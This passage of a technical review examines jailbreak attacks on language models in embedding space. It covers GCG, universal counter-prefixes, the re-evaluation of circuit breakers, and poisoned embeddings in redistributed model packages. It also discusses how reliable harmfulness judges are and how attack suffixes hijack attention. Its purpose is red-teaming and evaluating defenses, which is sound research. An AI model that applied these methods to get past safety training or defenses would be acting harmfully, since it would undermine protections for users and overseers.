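A gradient predicts how the loss will change after a small change to the embeddings. This prediction is usually accurate enough when the attacker can adjust the vectors freely, so one forward and backward pass through the model is enough to update every number in every vector. The prediction may be wrong for text, because replacing a token changes its embedding by a large amount. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist replacement tokens. It then runs the model on many candidates to find which one lowers the loss, makes that single replacement and repeats the process.

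In the 2023 experiments, the attack needed an average of 8.8 passes to make Llama 2 produce the target opening, and it succeeded on every request in a standard collection. Schwinn and colleagues later reported that attacks on single requests took nine iterations on average, and that embedding attacks were four orders of magnitude faster than comparable text attacks.

The advantage looks smaller when measured in time. Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) timed a batched embedding attack in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* at about 5 seconds per request on one H100 GPU. Six text attacks, which together tried 727 prompts per request, took 1,731 seconds, about 350 times as long. Some of the six use no gradients, so this ratio compares two ways of testing a model rather than two versions of one algorithm.

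Free vectors also make stronger attacks possible, however long the search takes. Every text is also a sequence of vectors, so for the same number of positions $m$, embeddings of $D$ numbers and a vocabulary with embeddings $V$,

$$\min_{a \in \mathbb{R}^{m \times D}} \mathcal{L}(a;x,y) \;\le\; \min_{a \in V^m} \mathcal{L}(a;x,y)$$

In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) generated random strings, which no model could have seen in training, and optimized vectors to make Llama models reproduce them. One vector was enough for 150 characters and ten for more than 400, although some runs failed and had to start again. The result is plausible because a vector of 4,096 numbers stored at 16 bits each holds about 65,000 bits of information, while a random string of 150 characters from their set of 94 holds only about 980.

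Each model has its own embedding space, so vectors optimized to attack one model do not transfer to another, whereas text strings sometimes do. The attacker needs gradients from the target model or an exact copy of it, and a way to feed vectors into the target.

### One request or many

The objective above describes an individual attack, with new vectors for each request. A universal attack looks for a single sequence that works for a whole collection of $N$ requests:

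$$\min_{a}\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}(a;x_i,y_i)$$

An attacker optimizes a universal counter-prefix once and then uses it on requests that weren't part of the optimization, just as a defender does with a safety prefix. An individual attack is easier because the attacker only has to fit the vectors to one request.

Schwinn and colleagues optimized universal vectors for Llama 2 on 130 harmful requests and tested them on the other 390 in the collection. After 90 iterations, 93.6% of the attacks succeeded. For comparison, they fine-tuned the model to remove its safety training, which gave a success rate of 88.8% after 50 iterations. The universal attack reached that rate after 30 iterations and needed much less memory, though their figure of "25%" could mean a quarter of the memory or a quarter less.

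The universal vectors also showed signs of overfitting. Vectors from the last iteration did worse than those from earlier ones. For both Llama models in the study, universal attacks with five or ten vectors did better on unseen requests when they were optimized on fewer examples, probably because the optimizer then ran for fewer steps. More vectors didn't always help either. On Vicuna, the success rate of universal attacks fell from 87.1% to 71.2% as the number of vectors grew. A lower loss on the target openings therefore doesn't always mean a higher success rate, even by the study's lenient measure, which counted any reply without a typical refusal phrase as a success.

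### Knowledge that a model was meant to forget

Schwinn and colleagues also used the attack to test unlearning, training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. They attacked a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. On 55 questions about the books, the original model answered 34.5% correctly and the unlearned model 3.6%. Under the best embedding attack, the unlearned model produced the right answer to 30.9%. The target openings did not contain the answers, so the optimizer could not simply have inserted them.

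That is 17 questions instead of 2, but the two figures were counted differently. The 3.6% allows one reply per question, while the 30.9% counts a question as answered if any of many replies contains the right answer, including some read out from the model's intermediate layers. With the final layer alone, the best result was 25.5%. Sampling 100 replies per question without an attack gave 27.8%, so most of the apparent gain came from asking repeatedly. The experiment shows convincingly that the knowledge was still in the model, but it shows much less about what the optimized vectors contributed. Combining the attack with repeated sampling reached 38.2%, more than the original model achieved with one reply per question.

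Chen, Xu and colleagues object to any use of such attacks as a test of unlearning. They tested partly on invented facts about fictional writers, and counted how many vectors an attack needed to extract each one. With Llama 2, the average was 3.07 before the model was trained on the facts, 2.95 after training, and between 3.06 and 3.40 after unlearning, depending on which of seven methods was used. None of these differences was statistically significant. If an attack can extract a fact equally easily from a model that never knew it, its success can't show whether a model remembers the fact.

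Their targets, however, were the full answers, so the vectors could have contained the information themselves, as they did with random strings. The Harry Potter experiment avoids this problem because its targets left the answers out. But the problem affects any test that counts an attack as successful because the model produced the target, since the vectors can force the model to write that text. Only the text after the target can show what the model itself contributes.

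### The circuit-breaker re-evaluation

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a defense that seemed to resist even attacks with free vectors. The defense changes a model's internal states instead of teaching it to refuse more often. Training pushes the hidden states for harmful text until they are at right angles to those of the original model. A second loss term keeps the hidden states for harmless text close to where they were. When the trained model begins a harmful answer, its output is supposed to break down.

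Zou and colleagues argued that circuit breakers should work against any attack, because they act on the harmful answer rather than the input that provoked it. They included an embedding-space attack in their tests as a worst case. It succeeded 92.1% of the time against Mistral 7B with ordinary safety training and 15.7% of the time with circuit breakers. For Llama 3 8B, the rate fell from 80.4% to 9.6%.

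These numbers looked suspicious to Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*. In image recognition, where researchers have studied such attacks for much longer, an attacker who can change a continuous input without any limit should always succeed. They kept the original code and the original judge, a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark, and made three changes to the attack:

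- They replaced the optimizer, whose results had depended heavily on the size of its steps, with one that uses only the sign of each component of the gradient.
- They started the vectors from the embeddings of a meaningful sentence. The original attack had started from a row of identical letters, and after producing the target opening, the models often just went on writing that letter.
- They generated 20 responses per request at different points in the optimization, and counted a success if the judge found any of them harmful.

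| Attack on the circuit-breaker models | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| New optimizer and starting point | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| The same, with 20 responses per request | 100% | 100% |

The first two changes required no extra resources and did not alter how successes were counted, so the rise to 57.2% and 51.7% best shows how much the original test underestimated the attack. The last step also changed what counts as a success. It is still a fair test for a model with public weights, because an attacker with a copy can generate 20 responses with almost no effort and keep the most harmful one.

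Repeated tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses would report at least one false success among 20 independent harmless responses 64% of the time. Schwinn and Geisler checked 20 responses by hand and found one that the judge had wrongly labeled harmful, but several other attempts at the same request had succeeded. Among 20 responses that the judge had labeled harmless, three were harmful. The conclusion that the defense fails against this attacker doesn't depend on this small manual check, although the exact figure of 100% does.

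The low rates in the original test came from a weak attack, and a visible sign of this was rows of repeated letters in place of an answer. Schwinn and Geisler did no tuning and expected a more careful attack to be even more efficient. The 2023 paper had already warned that most defenses in image recognition were broken in later tests, often by standard attacks that were available when the defenses came out. Reports of high robustness to free vectors therefore deserve particular suspicion, because no other attack on the input has fewer restrictions.

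Circuit breakers did no worse against this attack than other methods. It also succeeded 100% of the time against the ordinary versions of Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral. Schwinn and Geisler add that it is unrealistic to assume attackers have access to the embeddings of closed models, whose users can usually submit only text, so the attack matters mainly for models with public weights. Zou and colleagues had said something similar about their own test. The re-evaluation does not establish how well circuit breakers resist text attacks.

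Beyer and colleagues found that a model's weakness to embedding attacks predicted its weakness to text attacks fairly well. But if the aim was only to rank models, asking the harmful questions without any attack worked better, with a rank correlation of 0.94, provided there were at least 50 questions.

### Changing the embeddings of existing words

*Soft Prompt Threats* left the request's own embeddings alone for fear of damaging its meaning. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, found that this fear was largely unfounded. Their attack, PEO, adds no vectors. It adjusts the embeddings of the words already in the prompt, $E$, and penalizes distance from the originals, $E_0$:

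$$\min_{E}\; -\log p_\theta(y \mid E) + \lambda\lVert E - E_0\rVert^2$$

The changes were so small that every vector was still closest to its original token, so converting the vectors back into text would give exactly the original prompt. Even so, on the same requests that Schwinn and colleagues had used, two language-model judges agreed that 72% to 79% of the responses were harmful, depending on the model. On the harder HarmBench requests, the range was 38% to 50%.

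PEO also scored higher than *Soft Prompt Threats*, GCG and a third attack on all four models. The comparison somewhat favors PEO, because it could try a failed request up to three more times with a different target, while the other attacks ran only once. On Llama 2, the extra attempts raised the share of replies without a refusal phrase from 22% to 60%.

Saglam and Kalogerias tried and failed to run Test-Time Safety Alignment in reverse. The failure was probably due to their weak random search rather than robust safety training, since PEO used gradients to find harmful answers in the same kind of neighborhood, though on other models.

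*Circumventing Safety Alignment in Large Language Models Through Embedding Space Toxicity Attenuation* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) and *Embedding Poisoning* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also consider an attacker who tampers with a model and then passes it on. Developers often download models from public platforms as a package of weights and code. The attacker alters the embeddings before they enter the first layer but leaves the weights unchanged, so a check of the weights alone would find no difference. Whoever runs the package types ordinary text and sees nothing unusual, yet the model answers requests that it would normally refuse.

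Zhang and colleagues compared the embeddings of 50 words that made Llama 2 refuse a request and 50 harmless words. A linear classifier could tell the two groups apart with 97.5% accuracy, and the model's refusals roughly followed a word's distance from the dividing line. Their attack weakened the features that separate the groups, and its average success rate was 88.6% on five open models and 77.4% on models with additional safety tuning. It also did some damage to ordinary abilities, lowering performance on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by almost 8%.

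Yuan and colleagues gradually increased a perturbation to the embeddings. The model refused when the perturbation was small, understood and answered the request when it was larger, and wrote about something else when it was larger still. Their search for the middle range needed no gradients and took about 42 queries per request, with an average success rate of 96.4% over six models.

Anyone who can insert code between the embedding table and the first layer could also remove a safety prefix, as could an attacker who holds the weights.

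### What counts as a success

Most of the figures above depend on a program that decides which responses are harmful, and different programs give very different results. *Soft Prompt Threats* reported a 100% success rate on Llama 2, using a list of refusal phrases to judge replies and counting a success if any reply during the optimization passed. Yuan and colleagues reran the attack, used classifiers to judge the complete answers, and got 74%. Li and colleagues judged one final response per request, required two language models to agree that it was harmful, and got 49%. The three studies also used different requests and settings, so the judge accounts for only part of the difference.

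Li and colleagues scored the same responses by checking for refusal phrases and by using the two language models as judges, so any difference in the scores comes from the judge. The table shows the success rates in that order, in percent, on 520 requests.

| Model | *Soft Prompt Threats* | GCG | PEO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 69.8 / 46.2 | 81.4 / 29.0 | 70.6 / 78.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 40.6 / 49.2 | 55.4 / 37.5 | 59.6 / 71.7 |
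| Qwen3 4B | 18.9 / 18.3 | 15.4 / 8.5 | 38.7 / 72.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.7 / 18.1 | 48.5 / 23.5 | 88.3 / 75.6 |

On Llama 3.2, *Soft Prompt Threats* looks almost as strong as PEO by the first measure but only a quarter as strong by the second. It even falls behind GCG, although free vectors can always reach a loss at least as low as tokens can. The two factors in the objective make this result expected, since the vectors made the target opening likely but the text after it was often worthless.

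When Li and colleagues read the disputed responses, they found several recurring kinds of false success. One reply promised instructions for a bomb but listed flour, water, salt and baking powder. Others repeated a single token hundreds of times, turned a request for malicious code into a screenplay, or refused in Chinese, which a list of English phrases cannot detect. False refusals were also common. A response that gives harmful instructions in full counts as a refusal if it ends with a warning that all this is illegal. For *Soft Prompt Threats*, 33% of all responses were false successes and 15% were false refusals.

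Schwinn and colleagues offered other evidence that the answers were real. Their toxicity classifier rated most models' responses as significantly more toxic under attack, and responses tended to be more toxic when the attack loss was lower. The responses also had lower perplexity, meaning the text was more predictable to a language model. Lower perplexity is weak evidence of quality, because endless repetition is also predictable, and the 2023 paper reports that attacked models sometimes kept repeating one phrase.

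Language models used in place of the list of phrases can also misjudge responses. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared automated judges with the majority votes of human readers on 596 responses. A classifier built for the purpose found 97.4% of the harmful responses, and 83.5% of the responses it flagged were harmful. Three general chat models rarely flagged harmless responses but found only 6% to 65% of the harmful ones. If half of a set of responses were harmful, these rates would give an ASR of about 58% with the classifier and less than 4% with the least sensitive chat model.

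*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), for which Schwinn is the corresponding author, is even more pessimistic. It draws on 6,642 human labels for responses to several text attacks. Four widely used judges did only slightly better than chance on a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. One of the judges was the HarmBench classifier, which had also judged the circuit-breaker models. Even when the judges agreed, they could be wrong. The paper recommends multiplying a reported ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are really harmful. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported rate had the lowest rate after this correction.

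The sample was hard to judge because people labeled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged, which left out most of the obvious refusals that any judge gets right. The study did not test embedding-space attacks or models with special defenses. According to the study, circuit breakers, which make a model produce garbled text, might confuse judges even more.

These errors affect how much real harm an attack causes more than whether it defeats the defense. Someone who has the vectors can generate many responses and discard the useless ones, so a true success rate of 18% per response is still a serious failure. But the errors can distort comparisons between defenses, because a defense that only makes responses incoherent and one that only makes them sound cautious can get misleading scores in opposite directions.

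### The missing test on safety prefixes

None of these studies tested an embedding-space attack against a learned safety prefix. The attacks on circuit breakers and safety-tuned models had to overcome changes to the model's weights. The strongest test of DefensiveTokens used GCG, which is limited to text, and Li and colleagues tested no defenses.

The nearest case is a smaller experiment by Zou and colleagues on a model that accepts images. They optimized an image's pixels, within a fixed limit, to make the model comply with 133 harmful requests, and one of the defenses they compared was a handwritten prompt asking the model to avoid harmful responses. Circuit breakers reduced compliance by 84% relative to the undefended model and by 85% relative to the model with the safety prompt, so the prompt made practically no difference. A learned prefix might do better than a handwritten one, as DefensiveTokens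 did against GCG, but an attacker who can optimize embedding vectors freely is also less constrained than one who can only change pixels.

In mathematical terms, a prefix $t$ hardly changes the attacker's problem, which becomes

$$\min_{a}\; -\log p_\theta(y \mid [t;x;a])$$

The prefix stays constant during the attacker's optimization, so an attacker who knows it can compute gradients exactly as before, and its five additional vectors add little computation to each pass. The prefix could still affect how low the loss gets and how many steps that takes, but nobody has measured either.

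GCG's 48.8% success rate against DefensiveTokens is a minimum for an attacker who can place free vectors where GCG placed its tokens. Such an attacker could match this rate without further optimization by submitting the embeddings of the same strings.

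## How a safety prefix and a counter-prefix compete inside the model

A safety prefix and a counter-prefix can both influence the answer only through attention, the one operation that carries information between positions. At every later position, both contribute to the same weighted sums, so an attacker can reduce the safety prefix's weight in those sums or add a contribution that offsets it.

### A toy example with one attention head

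Each layer contains several attention heads, which perform the same operation with different weights. From the vector at each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value. The score $s_{ij}$ measures how well the query at position $i$ matches the key at position $j$. The head turns these scores into shares of attention,

$$w_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{r \le i} e^{s_{ir}}}$$

and outputs the sum of the values, each multiplied by its share. The shares add up to 1, so whatever one position gains, the others lose.

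The sum covers only positions up to and including $i$, so text after the prefix cannot change the prefix's keys and values in any layer.

In a toy attention head with invented scores, one safety vector has a score of 5 and ten ordinary tokens each have a score of 0. The safety vector gets $e^5/(e^5+10)$, or 94%, of the attention. An attacker then adds either one free vector with a score of 8 or real tokens, whose scores we assume are at most 3.

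| Added by the attacker | Safety vector | Ten content tokens | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94% | 6% | – |
| One free vector, score 8 | 5% | 0.3% | 95% |
| One real token, score 3 | 83% | 6% | 11% |
| Ten real tokens, score 3 | 41% | 3% | 56% |

Because the formula is exponential, small differences in score produce large differences in share. If the attacker's vector scores three points higher than the safety vector, its share is 20 times as large. It would take about 148 real tokens at the cap to match the single free vector.

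The prefix also loses influence when the input is long. With 1,000 content tokens instead of ten, the safety vector's share would be 13% even without an attack. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (Wang, Chen et al., 2025) describes this trade-off and attributes the poor results of learned prefixes in modern models to it. The paper studies prefix-tuning, a stronger relative of prompt tuning that inserts learned vectors at every layer. It is unclear how much the problem affects DefensiveTokens. On the InjecAgent test, which uses very long prompts, the five vectors did poorly on Qwen2.5 but very well on Llama 3.1, where only 0.6% of attacks succeeded.

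A vector's effect depends on its value as well as its share of attention. If the attacker's vector had a score of 5, it and the safety vector would each get 48% of the attention. If its value were also the exact opposite of the safety vector's, the two contributions would cancel, despite the safety vector's large share of attention.

To counter the safety vector, an attacker needs a vector whose key attracts the same queries but whose value points the other way. This is possible in principle because the head computes keys and values with different matrices. Submitting the negative of the safety vector would not work. In a simple head without added constants, it would reverse the key as well as the value, so a query that scored 5 against the safety vector would score −5 against its negative and give it almost no attention.

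Llama 3.1 8B is far more complicated than this toy model. It has 32 layers with 32 heads each, and a vector that attracts attention in one head may not in another. Attention scores also depend on the query and on the distance between positions. Feedforward blocks transform the vectors between attention operations. Most importantly for the size of the learned vectors, a normalization step rescales every vector before a head uses it.

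### What the size of the vectors does

In Llama 3.1 8B, the vocabulary embeddings have an average 1-norm (the sum of the absolute values of their 4,096 numbers) of 34, and the largest is 47. Chen and colleagues measured an average 1-norm of 4,332 for DefensiveTokens. They infer that it would be almost impossible to find real tokens that defend as well, and they attribute the prefix's advantage over written prompts to the larger space the optimizer can search.

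Most of this gap existed before training began. Numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution have an average absolute value of about 0.8, so the random starting vectors have an expected 1-norm of about 3,270. Training added roughly a third to that. The large size therefore comes partly from the starting point and does not show that the defense needs vectors this large.

It would be natural to assume that a vector 127 times as large gets a score 127 times as high, but normalization prevents this. Llama models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers by their typical size:

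$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = g \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_k x_k^2}}$$

The learned numbers in $g$ rescale each component. Multiplying $x$ by any positive constant leaves the result unchanged, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that programs add to avoid division by zero. *CWM* (2026), a paper on controlling how models use retrieved documents, makes this point about Llama 3.1 8B itself. In the first layer, a safety vector's score therefore depends on its direction and hardly at all on its length.

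A prefix vector's length can matter in later layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector already at a position, and the next layer works on the sum. If the vector starts out very large, these additions barely change its direction. *The Gate Always Closes* (2026) describes this effect for prefixes in a vision-language model, where the inserted vectors were 36 times as large as the text embeddings. Their keys were not 36 times as large, but the original vectors still dominated the content at their positions. DefensiveTokens probably keep their learned direction through many layers for the same reason, although Chen and colleagues did not trace this.

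The same study found that a position can attract attention without contributing anything specific, so attention shares can be misleading. Inserted positions that held only zeros attracted about 38 times the chance level of attention, while those that held content at full strength, scaled to the size of text embeddings, attracted only about twice the chance level.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) shows how direction can produce this result in attention sinks, which are positions that attract heavy attention across many inputs. It reports that some positions develop very large internal values, which normalization turns into bounded and nearly constant vectors. In the heads that attend to these positions, the positions' keys lie closer to the usual queries than other keys do. A safety prefix might work through the same geometry, but this is a guess.

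The defender's advantage over a text-only attacker therefore comes mainly from the choice of direction, and length helps preserve it. A defender with free vectors can choose any direction in 4,096 dimensions, while an attacker limited to Llama's vocabulary has 128,000 fixed choices at each position. This restricts the attacker only partly, because a real token's vectors in deeper layers also depend on the text before it. A well-chosen string can therefore produce internal states that can't be predicted from any single embedding. GCG succeeds against DefensiveTokens in about half the cases, which is evidence of this.

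Chen and colleagues' comparison with written prompts doesn't isolate this advantage either, because the search method differed as well as the space.

An attacker who can submit embeddings can choose vectors of any direction and length available to the defender, and can even start from the same random distribution. This is an inference from what each side can submit, not a measurement.

### What a prefix can and cannot change

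Some of the toy's behavior holds exactly in real models. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, proved that a prefix has only two effects on a head in the first layer. Let $o_i$ be the head's output at a later position without the prefix, $\alpha_i$ the prefix's share of attention there and $v_t$ the value of a single prefix vector. The output with the prefix is

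$$o_i' = (1-\alpha_i)\,o_i + \alpha_i v_t$$

The prefix scales down the attention head's original output and adds a vector with a fixed direction. The rest of the input affects only how much of that vector the head adds. With five prefix vectors, the addition can be any weighted combination of five values, but Petrov and colleagues found that the relative weights in trained prefixes barely changed with the input.

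In a prompt injection, a safety prefix therefore reduces a first-layer head's attention to the injected instruction and to the user's instruction in the same proportion. It can change the ratio between them only in later layers, where it has already altered the vectors that the heads compare.

A counter-prefix faces a similar restriction. In the toy example, the safety vector gets 15 times as much attention as all the content together, and the attacker's vector leaves that ratio unchanged. When the attacker's vector takes attention from the safety prefix, it also takes attention from the harmful request, whose share falls from 6% to 0.3%. Unlike a fixed prefix, attack vectors placed after the request can attend to it and carry information about it forward. Petrov and colleagues point out that their results may not cover soft prompts placed at the end, because the deeper states of such vectors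 depend on everything before them.

Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences on small models. They trained a one-layer model to sort digits in ascending order, which it did with 91% accuracy, and then tried to teach it descending order. Retraining all the weights gave 85% accuracy, while prefix-tuning gave 0%. But when a model had learned four tasks and the input didn't specify which one to perform, a prefix could select any of them with at least 90% accuracy. A prefix could also combine two learned skills, sorting digits and adding one to each, with 93% accuracy.

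These experiments suggest that prefixes mostly select among abilities a model already has, which would explain why a counter-prefix can cancel a safety prefix. The undefended model can both follow an injected instruction and ignore it. A safety prefix makes ignoring the instruction more likely but does not remove the ability to follow it, so a counter-prefix only has to make following it more likely again. Petrov and colleagues similarly take the success of adversarial prompts as a sign that safety training masks undesirable skills. However, their evidence comes from toy tasks, and they leave open how far the limits apply to large models.

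Wang and colleagues examined large models and found that prefixes changed the models' attention patterns considerably. This is consistent with the proof, which rules out such changes only in the layer where the prefix enters. A constant added in one layer can still change what the next layer attends to.

Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, find similar limits by treating a trained network as a Bayesian predictor that uses its input as evidence about which task it faces. A prompt can shift the prediction toward tasks covered by training, but some changes require new weights. In this picture, a safety prefix is evidence for one kind of behavior and a counter-prefix is evidence against it. If the safety prefix makes safe behavior 100 times as likely relative to unsafe behavior, an equally strong counter-prefix would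 restore the original odds. The analogy is loose for free vectors, since the model never encountered anything like them in training.

### Universality theorems

Other theorems seem to imply the opposite, that a prefix can make a model do almost anything. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) constructs a transformer that prompt tuning can steer to approximate any function in a broad class. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, show that even a single attention head can be enough to approximate any continuous function, given a long enough prefix.

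The universality proofs don't contradict the earlier limits, because the proofs use weights chosen to make the model easy to control, while the limits apply to a model whose weights are already fixed. The survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) adds that proving such a prefix exists doesn't show that training can find it.

Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, proved that the weights don't need to be specially chosen. For any reasonably smooth function, a one-layer attention network with random weights almost always has a soft prompt that makes it approximate that function. Their construction raises the prompt's attention scores until the input's attention to itself becomes negligible, much as the high-scoring vector does in the toy example. Greater precision requires more and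 larger prompt vectors, though a wider network can reduce the size needed. Their network has no normalization layers, so this result doesn't explain the size of DefensiveTokens.

These theorems do not guarantee that five vectors can protect Llama 3.1 against all injections, or that a few more vectors can undo that protection.

The theory gives a clearer reason why real tokens are harder to use. When the model always picks the most probable next token, one token from a vocabulary of size $V$ can produce at most $V$ different completions, but a free vector does not have this limit. With LLaMA 7B, the 32,000 possible tokens produced 24,426 distinct completions, while Petrov and colleagues found 46,812 distinct ten-token sequences in a non-exhaustive search over values of one free vector.

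Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that finding the best prompt made of real tokens is NP-hard, even for a single request and answer. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. They also proved that prompts of limited length made of real tokens cannot make a fixed model produce every possible set of answers.

These results describe the worst case and allow for specially constructed models. They also don't prove that gradient descent will find the best soft prompt. An attacker needs only a string that works, not the best one, and GCG often finds one. The evidence for the practical advantage of free vectors is the measured speed and success of embedding-space attacks.

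### A prompt as a temporary change of weights

Each layer's feedforward block begins by multiplying the vector it receives by a matrix $W$. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that a change in $W$ can reproduce the effect of a prompt on this step exactly. Let $h$ be the vector that enters the block without the prefix and $h_t$ the vector with it. The smallest change that gives the same result is

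$$\Delta W_t = \frac{W(h_t-h)\,h^\top}{\lVert h\rVert^2}$$

Multiplying this change by $h$ gives $W(h_t-h)$, which is the missing difference. The change is a rank-one matrix, meaning all its columns are multiples of a single vector. It does not affect the result for any input at right angles to $h$.

Adding a counter-prefix turns the vector into $h_{t,a}$. Measured from the same starting vector $h$, the total change in weights becomes

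$$\Delta W_{t,a} = \Delta W_t + \frac{W(h_{t,a}-h_t)\,h^\top}{\lVert h\rVert^2}$$

If the attacker can bring $h_{t,a}$ back to $h$, the second term cancels the first and the block behaves as if the prefix were absent. This follows from the algebra, but the algebra does not guarantee that suitable input vectors exist.

Exact cancellation throughout the model looks unlikely. Restoring one position in all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B would mean matching 131,072 numbers, while an attacker with five free vectors can adjust only 20,480. But the attacker only needs to change the few internal states that determine how the answer begins. In an injection, even approximate cancellation may succeed, because undefended models usually obey the injected instruction. In a jailbreak, the model may still refuse without the safety prefix, so the attacker also has to overcome its safety training.

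A model's weights do not change when it reads a prompt. The weight change that would have the same effect as the prompt differs for every position and every new token, so a safety prefix is not equivalent to one permanent edit. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) extended the proof to all layers of modern models. Its version for Gemma changes two matrices by rank-one amounts and adjusts a normalization scale. In tests on Gemma 3, a model with recalculated weights and no prompt produced almost the same probabilities as the original model with the prompt.

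Dherin and colleagues built the training signal in *The Safety Operator* on this equivalence. Their $\lambda$ measures how strongly the equivalent change stretches the vector entering the feedforward block.

The comparison with weights also suggests why fine-tuning could be harder to cancel than a prefix. An attacker can reduce the prefix's share of attention, but a permanent change to the weights acts on every token, including the attacker's. The GCG results for the two Llama models fit this explanation. Permanence can't be the only factor, though, because on Falcon3 the prefix resisted GCG better than some fine-tuned versions did.

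### Attention capture by jailbreak suffixes

The most direct evidence that attacks compete for attention comes from text-based attacks. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) generated 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and combined them with 741 harmful instructions. They focused on the fixed marker tokens the chat format places between the user's message and the model's answer.

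First, they blocked attention from these markers to the suffix in 1,000 successful attacks, and almost all of the attacks then failed. Blocking other routes from the suffix had much less effect. Even when the researchers supplied the agreeable opening themselves, blocking the markers' attention to the suffix stopped most attacks for most suffixes, so the suffix did more than produce the first few words.

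They then copied the attention outputs at the markers from successful attacks into failed ones with the same instruction, and most of the failed attacks then succeeded. Together, the two interventions show that this route was necessary for nearly all the attacks tested and usually sufficient.

To measure capture, Ben-Tov and colleagues looked at the last marker before the answer. If $Y$ is the total attention output there in one layer and $Y_a$ the part that comes from the suffix, the suffix's dominance score is

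$$D_a = \frac{\langle Y_a, Y\rangle}{\lVert Y\rVert^2}$$

The scores of all positions add up to 1. Unlike a simple share of attention, this measure takes the values into account, so a position that attracts attention but contributes nothing scores zero. GCG suffixes scored about 1.5 times as high as other kinds of suffix, including handwritten jailbreaks, while the harmful instruction's own contribution almost disappeared. The model could still answer the instruction, presumably because the suffix positions had already taken in information about it that the answer could attend to later.

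Suffixes that worked on more instructions also tended to have higher dominance. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation was a moderate 0.55 in the layer where it was strongest, and the relationship held even among attacks that ended in refusal. Two further experiments tested whether attention had a causal effect. In one, the researchers rewarded GCG for increasing the markers' attention to the suffix. In the other, they took the strongest 1% of contributions from the user's input to the markers and reduced them to a tenth of their size.

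| Model | Instructions broken by an average suffix: ordinary GCG → with attention reward | Success of existing attacks: before → after suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 11.2% → 20.9% | 60.0% → 9.3% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 35.1% → 38.6% | 60.0% → 16.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.1% → 9.5% | 60.0% → 23.7% |

Suppression lowered scores by at most 2.2 percentage points on two tests of ordinary usefulness. The suffixes came from attacks on the unmodified models, so the test of suppression was not adaptive. An attacker who knew about the suppression could spread the same influence over more positions and heads, as in the toy example, where ten weaker tokens together outweigh the safety vector.

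Most of the analysis concerns one small model, and all the optimized suffixes came from GCG. None of the models had a learned safety prefix, so it is an inference that counter-prefixes defeat such prefixes in the same way. An experiment could test this by measuring the dominance of the five DefensiveTokens at the last marker before and during a successful GCG attack. If their contribution stayed high while the attack succeeded, the attacker would have to be offsetting the prefix's effect there or bypassing it by another route.

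## Adversarial training with an attacker in embedding space

Instead of waiting for counter-prefixes, a defender can generate them during training and teach the defense to withstand them. This is adversarial training. If $S(a,t)$ is the success of attack $a$ against defense $t$, the defender wants to solve

$$\min_t \max_a S(a,t)$$

The inner search looks for the best attack on the current defense. The outer search then changes the defense so that this attack does badly, and the process repeats. The defense $t$ can be a prefix or the weights of the whole model.

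### Why the order of moves matters

In a toy game with invented success rates, the defender can choose among three prefixes and the attacker between two attacks.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix 1 | 0% | 100% |
| Prefix 2 | 100% | 0% |
| Prefix 3 | 40% | 40% |

If the attacker had to commit first, the defender could answer each attack with the prefix that stops it, and nothing would get through. But publishing a prefix commits the defender. The attacker can then use attack B against prefix 1 or attack A against prefix 2, so the defender does best with prefix 3, even though it stops neither attack completely. In every such game

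$$\min_t\max_a S(a,t) \;\ge\; \max_a\min_t S(a,t)$$

so moving second never costs the attacker anything and can help a lot.

The toy game also shows how training can fail. A defender who responds only to the latest attack switches between prefixes 1 and 2 forever. Training equally on both attacks leads to prefix 3, because its average attack success rate of 40% is lower than the 50% of the other two. In practice, the inner search finds only some of the possible attacks, so the defender minimizes the success of only those. A real attacker can search longer or elsewhere and may find others.

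### From images to embeddings

Researchers first developed adversarial training for image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after a tiny change to its pixels. In the version that Madry and colleagues published in 2018, the simulated attacker may move an image only within a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around the original. The attacker uses projected gradient descent: it repeatedly takes a step that increases the classifier's error and, if the step leaves the ball, moves the image back to the nearest point inside. The classifier then learns to label the altered image correctly.

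Text cannot be changed in such small steps, which makes the inner search slow. *MIXAT* (2025) estimates that R2D2, a 2024 method that trains a model on freshly generated GCG suffixes, cost about $192 for a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with about $20 for a method that searches in embedding space.

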